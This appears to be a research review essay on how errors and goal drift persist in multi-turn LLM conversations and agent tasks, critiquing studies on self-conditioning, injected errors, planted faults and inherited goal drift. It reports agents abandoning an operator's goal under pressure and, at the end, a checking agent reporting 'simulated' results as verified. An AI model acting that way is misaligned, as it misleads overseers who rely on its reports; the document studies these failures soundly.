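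Conversations that end before any failure are called censored, because we know only that any failure would have come later. Suppose 20 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1 and 16 of the remaining 80 fail at turn 2. Then 14 users leave, and 10 of the remaining 50 conversations fail at turn 3. The hazard is 20% at each turn, so the estimated survival through turn 3 is 0.8³, or 51%. Counting the 14 as successes would give 54%, and dropping them would give 47%. The calculation assumes that users don't leave because the conversation is about to go wrong.

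A Weibull curve allows the hazard to rise or fall steadily:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s sets how long conversations typically last, and the shape k sets the direction of the hazard. With s = 10, the curve gives:

| Shape k | Surviving after 5 turns | Surviving after 20 turns | Hazard at turn 1 | Hazard at turn 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 24% | 27% | 5% |
| 1 | 61% | 14% | 10% | 10% |
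| 2 | 78% | 2% | 1% | 17% |

A hazard that rises before the first failure shows that longer conversations are riskier, but not that deviations grow, because no deviation has occurred yet. To measure growth, the experimenter has to keep recording after the first failure.

A falling hazard can come from mixing easy and hard cases, as Zhao argued about agents' success rates. Suppose half of all conversations fail at a rate of 30% per turn and the other half at 2%. The overall hazard falls from 16% at turn 1 to about 3% at turn 10 because most of the fragile conversations have already failed, even though each conversation's own hazard stays the same. Ord had mentioned this effect earlier in a footnote. Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, and a Weibull curve fitted to the results had a shape of 0.53.

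Running the same conversation several times helps to separate the two explanations. Zhao shows that if difficulty multiplies the hazard and repeated runs are otherwise independent, then under a constant hazard two runs of a ten-turn task both succeed exactly as often as one twenty-turn run. With k = 2, they both succeed as often as one run of about 14 turns. The comparison also assumes that the first ten turns of a long task are as hard as a ten-turn task, which Zhao's own experiments contradict.

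Mixing conversations with different constant hazards can make the overall hazard fall but never rise, so a late rise is stronger evidence of a real change than a fall is. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, found both a fall and a late rise in 84,540 runs of a task based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow and stop, or keep waiting for two. The agent stopped at the first step in about 6% of runs. After that, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step.

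Some models, including GPT-4o mini, had an almost flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak later. The early failures may come partly from mixing, because each model's curve combines 64 sets of instructions. Agents told to play a child had almost nine times the odds of taking the marshmallow at a given step as those told to play an adult, though for a child that could also count as staying in character. Mixing constant hazards can't explain the late peaks, however.

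### Predicting when a model will give in

*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied survival analysis to 36,951 turns from nine models. The models answered questions from a set of 700 covering 39 subjects. If the first answer was right, the user challenged it up to eight times with standard messages such as "Are you sure?" or an insult. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations that stayed correct throughout counted as censored.

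The researchers used embeddings to measure how much each user message differed from the one before. A large jump greatly increased the hazard, by a factor of about 4.7 for GPT-4o in one statistical model. But conversations with a higher running total of these jumps survived 1.4 to 2.6 times as long. The researchers conclude that abrupt change is catastrophic, while gradual change protects a conversation because the model adapts.

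The second half of that conclusion is doubtful because the total can only grow while the conversation continues. If each message differs from the last by 0.5, a conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total of 0.5, and one that lasts eight turns has a total of 3.5. Longer conversations would therefore tend to have higher totals even if the jumps had no effect. The paper also contradicts the claim that high totals are protective when it describes the quarter of conversations with the highest totals as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 turns.

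The effect of abrupt change is more plausible but may have another cause. The messages come from eight templates, so the size of a jump depends on which template follows which. A large jump may mean only that the new message is more persuasive, for example because it names a wrong answer. In any case, the measured changes are in the user's messages, so they don't show whether drift in the model's own replies leads to more drift.

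The researchers also turned their best type of model into an alarm that goes off when the predicted chance of failure within two turns reaches a threshold. They tested it on 140 held-out conversations.

| | Failing conversations with an alert | Other conversations with an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival model | 76% | 19% |
| Simple threshold on drift | 62% | 32% |

The median warning came two turns before the failure, which is useful evidence that failures under pressure are partly predictable. However, 88 of the 140 conversations failed, a far higher rate than most operators would see.

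The reported calibration in the final rounds deserves less weight. One survival model has a prediction error of 0.000 at round 8, even though 52 of the test conversations never failed. The score for that round probably leaves out those conversations, in which case a model could get a perfect score by predicting that every conversation fails.

### Sudden breaks can average into a smooth decline

Suppose a support bot starts ten conversations following its instruction to be formal. At each turn from 1 to 10, it permanently drops the instruction in one more conversation. The share of formal replies falls steadily from 90% at turn 1 to zero at turn 10, although the change in each conversation happens in a single turn.

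In a second set of conversations, every bot has a 90% chance of replying formally at turn 1, 80% at turn 2, and so on, regardless of its earlier replies. The average is the same as in the first set, but the transitions from turn 4 to turn 5 are very different.

| | Sudden breaks | Gradual weakening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share formal at turn 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Formal at turn 5 after a formal reply at turn 4 | 83% | 50% |
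| Formal at turn 5 after an informal reply at turn 4 | 0% | 50% |

An experimenter therefore needs to follow individual conversations past their first failure. Lining them up at that failure isn't enough, because a yes-or-no score always jumps there, even if the underlying probability changed slowly.

Camassa and Shiller found that, averaged over instructions, models stopped using fixed phrases abruptly but drifted away from task instructions more gradually. The gradual curve combines translation, coding, personas and stated preferences, so it could be an average of sharp changes that happened at different points for different instructions.

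A student's exploratory study examined 26 individual dialogues with Llama 3.1 70B, of which 14 instructed the model never to use contractions and 12 tested safety instructions. The model broke its instruction in 21 of the 26, and 20 of those failures looked abrupt, most often around turn 10. But the study covered only one model, and that model failed in all 12 safety dialogues, leaving no successful ones for comparison. The study also recorded activations only every five turns, so a change in them that took three or four turns could look instantaneous.

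## Errors already present in the model's own history

When a model makes mistakes on two turns in a row, the first may have caused the second, or both turns may have been hard. Researchers can separate the two explanations by rewriting the model's earlier replies. They choose what share of those replies contain errors, leave the user's messages unchanged, and measure accuracy at a fixed later turn.

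### A running sum with injected errors

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model first reads a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model replies with only the running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

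A turn counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount. Suppose it wrote 60 instead of 57, and the next word is worth −64. The reply −4 counts as correct, although the true total is −7. The extra 3 carries into every later total but counts as only one error. A falling score should therefore mean that the model is making new mistakes.

The error-free history is the key control. The change in a model's score between turn 1 and turn 100 of that history measures the effect of length alone. To measure the effect of the errors, the score at turn 100 is compared with the score after an equally long history that contains them. If a model scored 98% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 after a clean history, and 70% at turn 100 after a history with errors in half its replies, length would account for 8 points of the loss and the errors for 20.

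Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the share of injected errors in the history rose. They call this further drop self-conditioning.

Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but they were no better at handling histories that contained errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, including a pattern of wrong totals. The largest models had only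 20 to 50 runs each, so a measured accuracy of 90% would have a standard error of 4 to 7 percentage points.

Self-conditioning doesn't necessarily make errors grow without limit. Suppose a model makes errors at 5% of turns after a clean history, and the rate rises by half a point for each percentage point of errors in the history. If the conversation runs without intervention, the error rate settles at 10%, double the clean-history rate, because 5% plus half of 10% is 10%. The return to this level is slow, since each new turn barely changes the share of errors in a long history. If that share is 20 points too high at turn 20, it is still about 10 points too high at turn 80. The error rate would keep rising toward 100% only if it rose by more than one point for each point of errors in the history. An experimenter therefore needs to measure how steeply the error rate rises with past errors,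 as well as whether it rises.

### Thinking and shorter histories

Qwen3 models can also "think", writing out their reasoning before they answer. The software deletes this reasoning from the history before the next turn. With thinking switched on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level whatever the error rate in the history, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The reinforcement learning these models received, which rewards successful answers, may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context. Alternatively, the models may work out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is no longer in the context. Ordinary models still showed the effect when asked to reason step by step, but we can't tell from this which explanation is right, because those models lacked this training and also kept their earlier reasoning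 in the context.

It is unclear how the scoring fits with the researchers' finding that the thinking models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. A model that ignored those answers would have to add up all 100 values again at turn 100. If its total at turn 99 was false, the true total at turn 100 would be scored as the wrong change, so its score should have collapsed. Perhaps the models did start from the last total without mentioning it. If the program instead compared the answers with the true total, ordinary models would have lost marks for adding correctly to a false one, and part of their decline would come from earlier errors carried forward.

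Cutting old turns also helped. When Gemma 3 12B was given only its most recent turns, it performed better with fewer of them. This works because the task needs only the last total and the new word. But a shorter window reduces both the length of the context and the errors in it, so the result doesn't show which of the two had hurt performance. Telling models to check their previous answer first was less successful. The Gemma models improved at first but then ran out of context, while the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

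To see whether something similar happens in realistic tasks, the researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. These figures are rough because an agent that repeats a failed action may be stuck for other reasons.

### Wrong drafts of the same answer

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (*Contextual Drag*, 2026) found that reasoning models can be vulnerable to errors too. They gave each model a question with one or two wrong solutions to it, and told the model to check them before writing its own. The wrong solutions were real attempts by the three open models that had done best on that task. The study covered 11 reasoning models and eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles.

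The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Because of the cost, the researchers tested the closed models only on competition mathematics.

| Model | AIME, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | GPQA, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% | 83% | | | |
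| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% | 92% | | | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% | 40% | 58% | 36% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% | 21% | 47% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 55% | 31% | 31% | 58% | 34% | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 20% | 11% | 48% | 27% | 20% |

The open models' losses are large, but they were measured only on questions that the draft-writing models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. On MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test, only 569 of 2,629 questions were of this kind, so the drop over the whole test would probably be much smaller. The evidence on the strongest models is weak. One wrong draft lowered GPT-5's average score over four competitions by about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 2, and each competition had only 10 to 21 problems.

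A warning that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem. Accuracy still fell substantially on most of the tests. Recognising the error unaided helped some models more than others. When the Nemotron models correctly judged a draft to be wrong, their accuracy recovered to around its normal level or above. GPT-OSS-20B scored 52% on AIME 2024 without a draft and 18% with one, but only 29% even in the runs where it had correctly rejected the draft. (These runs are a selected group, so the comparison is only approximate.)

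Cheng and colleagues found that models reuse part of the structure of a rejected draft when they play the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote attempts that were closer to it than their usual attempts were.

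The researchers also ran GPT-OSS-20B in a loop, using each answer as the draft for the next attempt. Its accuracy gradually declined, while a majority vote over independent attempts kept improving. This comes closer to showing that errors grow than the single-draft tests do, because the model was responding to its own output, whether right or wrong.

GPT-OSS-20B scored 18% on AIME 2024 when given one wrong draft. Fine-tuning it to start over after rejecting a draft raised that score to 41%, still short of 52%. The fine-tuned model also made less use of correct drafts.

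These results don't contradict the finding on thinking models, although both studies include Qwen3 8B and 32B. In the running-sum task, the earlier errors were bare numbers given in reply to earlier words, and the model had a new addition to do. In Contextual Drag, the error was a full, plausible solution to the question the model still had to answer. Thinking may stop a model from continuing a pattern of errors without protecting it from a specific wrong idea. Sinha and colleagues' claim that "Thinking fixes self-conditioning" is therefore too broad if self-conditioning means any harm from earlier errors.

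The harm from wrong drafts probably doesn't come from the amount of text they add. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small code models lost 6.1 points when they were given their own failed program, but none when they were given a similar amount of code that solved other tasks. Because that code was correct as well as unrelated, the comparison doesn't show whether a failed program for an unrelated task would do harm.

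### The same error from the model or the user

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models treat an error differently when it appears as their own. In one version the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's reply already begins "The answer is 3". In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer. The model then continues from there, and a judge checks whether it reaches the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

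blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's error)/(accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary chat examples rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

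The two versions differ both in the apparent author of the error and in whether the model is in the middle of the reply containing it or starting a new reply to a user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate these factors. An error from an earlier turn of a conversation falls between the two versions, since the model wrote it but has since begun a new reply.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested that intermediate case on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A wrong answer was placed in either the model's earlier turns or the user's message, and the same question was asked again. On geometry problems, accuracy fell by an average of 37% when the error was the model's and 39% when it was the user's. On coding problems, it fell by 36% when the error was the model's and 45% when it was the user's. For completed turns, the apparent author made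 much less difference than Tsui's figure might suggest. It mattered more for opinions on controversial claims. Models switched sides in 28% of replies when the opposing view was in their own earlier turns and 18% when it came from the user.

Models were more likely to copy an error when it appeared repeatedly in their history. Nam and colleagues gave three small models histories in which one to five of their earlier turns contained the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 10% to 42% after one such turn and by 24% to 62% after five, depending on the model. In a separate test on GPQA, 70% of Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers matched the injected one after two repetitions, and 99% did after ten. The injected answers were random wrong options, so the model had no tendency to choose them beforehand. These experiments measure how strongly repeating an answer leads a model to copy it, but not how a single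 mistake would develop if the model wrote all the later turns itself.

### Injected errors differ from a model's own

An injected error may be easier for a model to spot than a natural one, even when the two look identical in the text. A model that calculates 7 × 8 as 54 will probably still get 54 after writing it down. But if an experimenter inserts 54 into the work of a model that would normally answer 56, the inserted number conflicts with the model's own answer.

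Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the solutions contained injected errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers then stopped a solution just after an error and let the model continue. Some of these errors came from the generator used in training, and others were natural errors made by a copy of the model trained only on correct solutions.

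| Model and task | Recognised injected errors | Recognised natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The generator did produce the kinds of error that models make naturally. Wu and colleagues took 100 faulty multiplications from each model and drew 10,000 injected errors at the point where the model had gone wrong. These included the model's exact mistake in 95% to 99% of cases. They conclude that a model's own errors depend on the context in which it makes them.

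Recognising an error was also not enough to fix it. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of injected errors but only 40% of natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the original mistake.

Other results support this. Nam and colleagues trained small models to ignore injected mistakes. The models then gave much better answers after injected mistakes, but did not reliably get better at correcting their own. When Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them, even when the errors were in the user's message. They may have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge to spot them. The 64.5% blind spot therefore applies to injected errors, and Tsui warns against reading it as the rate at which models fail to correct themselves in actual use.

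An injection study that uses random errors may therefore underestimate how long a model's own errors last. Simply comparing conversations with and without natural errors may overestimate it, because hard conversations make both the initial errors and later ones more likely.

An experimenter can avoid both problems by saving the conversation at turn k and sampling many replies from that context. The experimenter keeps a wrong reply and a right one, puts each into its own copy of the conversation, and continues both. The error is then one the model really makes, and the difficulty of the conversation is the same in both copies. If the model errs 5% of the time at that turn, it takes about 20 samples to get one wrong reply. Wrong replies may be longer or vaguer than right ones, so the experimenter should check whether such differences explain the result.

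### Early mistakes that arise naturally

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models instructions in pieces, which let the models make their own early mistakes. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message may calculate three hours. The correct answer is five, but the wrong calculation is already in the context when the last message arrives.

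"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries. Performance was 39% lower on average when models received the instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it whole. When all the pieces were in one message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had lost little information.

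Most of the decline was in consistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores from ten runs. The 90th percentile fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model could do well or badly on the same instruction, depending on how the conversation went. When they set the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user, the gap was still around 30 points in the two models they tested this way. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

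The fall in performance could come from scattered information as well as from the model's earlier replies. A variant in which the user repeats everything in a final message helps separate the two causes.

| Model | All pieces in one message | In pieces | In pieces, then repeated at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 59% | 77% |

The last message in the third version contains all the information in the first version, yet accuracy is still 14 to 18 points lower. Something earlier in the conversation must therefore be reducing accuracy, and the model's own wrong attempts are the most likely cause.

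The damage also depends on the task. When the models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, the translations were about as good as when they received it whole. Each sentence can mostly be translated alone, so an early mistake has little effect on later sentences.

In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how earlier replies affect the last one, using five models that included the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations of this kind, replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over models and tasks. In a subset where the gain was 0.069, filler text as long as the original replies gave a gain of 0.068, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length. Errors in the history may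 still do harm despite the small average gain, because the replacement also deletes correct work that the model could have used.

They then took 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with the full instruction, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model rewrite everything that followed. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the result. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48% of conversations.

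Chance could account for much of that 48%. Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation, using conversations that had originally gone badly. If rerunning the rest of a conversation without an edit succeeded 10% of the time, six attempts would rescue 47% of the conversations. For Qwen3 14B, they compared edited with unedited reruns and found that the edits gave an additional benefit. That comparison is the best evidence here that particular earlier replies cause later failures, but it covers only one of the five models.

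## Faults and inherited drift in agent tasks

When each turn of a task uses the results of earlier turns, a fault can stay in the context with no effect until a later turn uses it. Suppose the support bot notes the wrong purchase date at turn 3 but first uses the date at turn 9, to decide whether the customer can still get a refund. Its replies match those of a parallel run for five turns, and then the difference jumps. A growth factor can't describe this series, because the ratio of each difference to the previous one is zero divided by zero until the bot uses the date. The experimenter has to measure how long the fault stays unused and, separately, what happens after the bot uses it.

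Tools also affect whether the bot can catch and undo a mistake. If the bot sends the refund to a payment system that holds the real purchase date, the system may reject it, which gives the bot a chance to find its mistake. If the system pays out, correcting the date won't bring the money back.

### Planting faults in scientific problems

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciARP, a benchmark for following such faults. A language model divided each of 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into 3 to 13 turns that depend on one another. A model then planted faults of 13 kinds. Human reviewers and a model checked the tasks and the faults.

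Eight models, two each from the Gemini, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude families, attempted a clean and a faulty version of each task. Both versions ran live, so the agent's later replies could react to the fault. Both used the same settings, with a temperature of zero where the model allowed it, and each ran three times. From the faulty turn onwards, Claude Opus 5 and human annotators judged whether each turn used correct information, moved the task forward and reasoned validly. A turn passed a check only if both Claude Opus 5 and the annotators passed it.

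The table shows how far each score fell, in percentage points, when a task contained one fault. A task counts as solved only if the final answer is right and the reasoning behind it is valid.

| Where the fault is | Tasks solved | Correct information | Progress | Valid reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problem (renamed terms, changed units, changed symbols, missing conditions) | 9 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
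| Evidence (false premise, wrong citation, corrupted data, conflicting sources) | 22 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Reasoning (contradiction of an earlier result, correlation treated as cause, unsuitable method) | 51 | 15 | 23 | 30 |
| Conclusion (pressure to leave out uncertainty or defer to authority) | 32 | 22 | 17 | 32 |

Faults in the evidence hardly reduced the agents' progress. Corrupted data lowered the share of tasks solved by 44 points but lowered progress by only 2, so the agents mostly kept working and reached a wrong answer.

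The large drop for reasoning faults may partly measure obedience to the user. In one example, the agent correctly calculates an error of 10π/3 cubic centimetres. The user then says a worksheet records the figure as 20π/3 and tells the agent to use the recorded value, so an agent that obeys fails the task.

A model could do well on the clean tasks and still lose many points when given a false premise. GPT-5.6 solved 96% of one set of clean tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 89%, but a false premise lowered GPT-5.6's score by 31 points and Claude Opus 5's by only 17.

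### One fault, turn by turn

In another of the paper's examples, the agent compares how often missense variants (genetic changes that alter a protein) occur in patients and in a comparison group of parents. The data contain 19 variants from the patients and 6 from the parents, with 2 missense variants in each group. The fault relabels one of the parents' missense variants as synonymous, the term for a variant that leaves the protein unchanged.

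| Turn | Clean run | Faulty run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Form the two groups | 19 and 6 variants | 19 and 6 variants |
| 2. Remove unusable records | 19 and 6 variants | 19 and 6 variants |
| 3. Check the parents' variant types | 2 missense | 1 missense |
| 4. Count the parents' variants by type | 2 missense, 4 synonymous | 1 missense, 5 synonymous |
| 5. Calculate the parents' missense rate | 33.3% | 16.7% |
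| 6. Subtract the patients' rate | 22.8 points | 6.1 points |

The fault is present from the start but has no effect until turn 3. The effect then lasts to the end, although every calculation in the faulty run is correct. It doesn't grow, since the error is 16.7 points at both turn 5 and turn 6. The agent could probably have caught the fault, because the original data label the same variant as missense in a second field, which the fault apparently doesn't change.

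How long a fault takes to have an effect seems to depend largely on when the task calls for the faulty item. Of the failures caused by wrong citations, 74% appeared only after at least two further turns, as did 58% of those caused by corrupted data. Renamed terms, which the agent has to interpret straight away, took effect immediately in 94% of cases.

### What the persistence figure leaves out

Lyu and colleagues define the onset of a failure as the first turn at which the faulty run does worse than its paired clean run on information, progress or reasoning. They call the effect local if it is confined to that turn, recovered if it reaches later turns but then disappears, and persistent if it is still present at the last turn. Of the effects that lasted beyond their first turn, 17.1% recovered and 82.9% persisted.

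These percentages exclude faults that had no effect and faults whose effects lasted only one turn. Lyu and colleagues chart the one-turn effects but don't state their overall share in the text. Suppose that of 100 planted faults, 30 did nothing, 30 affected a single turn and 40 had longer effects. If 83% of those 40 persisted to the end, agents would have failed to recover from about 33% of all the planted faults, not 83%.

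The tasks are also short. If an agent had a 10% chance of repairing a fault at each remaining turn, 81% of the effects would persist to the end with two turns left, but only 35% with ten. The reported 82.9% could therefore come from slow but steady repair that the tasks cut off, and it can't be converted into a half-life without knowing how many turns were left in each case. An effect that first appears at the last turn is even harder to classify because it fits the definitions of both local and persistent.

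The source of the fault also often stays in the agent's context. The corrupted table remains there throughout, so in each later turn the agent may be responding to the table as well as to its own earlier mistake. The experiment shows how long the fault does damage, but not how much of that damage the agent's replies pass on to later turns.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Lyu and colleagues don't describe comparing clean runs with each other, though they probably could, since they ran every clean task three times. About 5% of turns in the clean runs failed the reasoning check. If these failures were random and independent, then in about a quarter of comparisons between two six-turn clean runs, the first would fail at least one turn that the second passed. The true share is probably lower, because a turn that is hard in one run is usually hard in the other.

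This matters most for the faults with the smallest effects. Wrong citations lowered the three turn-level scores by only 0.8 to 1.4 points on average. Chance failures can occur at any turn, so they would often look like delayed effects. The wrong citation may therefore not have caused some of the 74% of citation failures that surfaced late. Corrupted data lowered valid reasoning by 13.5 points, so its late failures are better evidence of a delayed effect.

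Faults planted late tended to do more harm, which Lyu and colleagues suggest may be because the agent has less time to recover. Moving a change of units from an early to a late turn increased the loss it caused from 3.7 to 10.9 points. The evidence is weaker for unsuitable methods. The loss from these rose from 30.6 to 37.3 points, but most of that rise came from Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the average for the other seven models rose from 28.8 to 31.9. Treating correlation as cause, however, did the most harm when the fault came in the middle of the task.

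### Holding a goal under pressure

A fault can also be a change of goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had an agent manage a fictional investment fund, one quarter per step. The operator's instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit, while the agent also received news stories and emails promoting a competing one, such as cutting emissions. Every stock served one goal or the other, so the agent's trades showed which goal it was following. The drift score was the difference between the share of the budget that went into stocks serving the operator's goal in a run without this pressure and the share in a run with it. Shares of 80% and 60% would give a score of 0.2.

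When the instructions simply stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 quarters. Their scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its one and only goal reduced the drift considerably.

The agents had more trouble in another version, where the instructions told them to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always invested its budget correctly in 240 runs with up to 64 such quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell all its old stocks. The other agents were also worse at selling the wrong stocks than at not buying more of them.

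A longer detour causes more drift, perhaps because the original instruction is further back in the context or because the agent has more examples of itself doing something else. Arike and colleagues tested the effect of distance by replacing the whole profit phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Nearly all the drift scores were much lower than after a real profit phase, so distance alone explains little of the drift.

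To test pattern-matching, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, commands and tool results with a meaningless sentence. Drift increased with the number of these nonsense examples. But an agent that copies the nonsense makes no trades, which is scored as maximum drift, so the test shows that agents can get stuck repeating a form of reply, which isn't quite the same as taking on a new goal. The models that drifted most here also tended to drift most in the original task, but few of these correlations were statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence "only suggestive".

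GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also continued each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when continuing Sonnet's history than when continuing its own. Sonnet made some wrong investments when continuing GPT-4o mini's history, which it never did when continuing its own. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant either, and Sonnet still did much better than GPT-4o mini whichever history it continued.

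### Taking over a history that has already drifted

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also changed the score to measure the current portfolio, so that an agent's score could return to zero after a mistake. The new score is the share of the budget in the wrong stocks plus half the share left uninvested.

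Every model except GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift for 30 quarters. Then the researchers gave the newer models a 30-quarter history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them manage the fund for 10 more quarters. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently recovered.

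Part of the problem was the portfolio the models inherited. When the history included a temporary goal, the newer models often put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they already held. GPT-5 mini recovered fully when the instructions said explicitly that the budget included existing holdings, but not when they left this out. Some of what the score counts as drift may therefore come from unclear instructions about whether to sell.

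Menon and colleagues don't report what happens when the newer models take over a GPT-4o mini history that stayed on goal, so some of the drift could come from continuing another model's work, whether or not that work had drifted. The pressure test also used a single drifted history for all ten runs of each model, so those runs are weak evidence of how the models would behave with other histories. Even ten runs in a row without drift are compatible with a true drift rate of up to about 26%.

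Agents can also continue behaviour that was correct until their instructions changed. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to demand low emissions. Qwen3 235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although their histories contained no mistakes. The reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched. The persistence in the first two models fits the pattern-matching explanation that models continue what they have been doing, whether or not it was right.

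Inherited drift was much weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the assigned goal was to put insured patients first and the pressure was to rank patients by how ill they were. The score was the share of possible misorderings that appeared in the queue. After taking over a drifted history from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3 235B showed notable lasting drift. In the version with a temporary goal, Qwen3 235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash did not fully recover.

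Menon and colleagues think the main reason is that sorting a queue is simpler than trading, with fewer tools and fewer possible actions. Past mistakes may also carry over less in the queue, because a new ordering replaces the old one and treated patients drop out, while a trader has to sell every wrong stock. But the two simulations also differ in length and in the values at stake, and the emergency-room tests had only five runs each, so the cause remains uncertain.

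### How far a natural fault travels

The starting point of a planted fault is known, but in an ordinary failure someone has to find it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 95 failed runs by teams of agents, identify the earliest fault that led to each failure, and record where the agents reused the resulting error.

The median number of recorded hops between a fault's origin and its visible symptom was five, with a range of two to eight. A hop is a reuse of the error and may span several steps. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps and the longest was 126. The fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. Human labellers had already marked the decisive mistake in these 88 runs, and the origin Claude identified was within one step of it in 59% of them.

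In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the final failure, but the agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In 41 runs, they received the evidence but never mentioned it. In 19, they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

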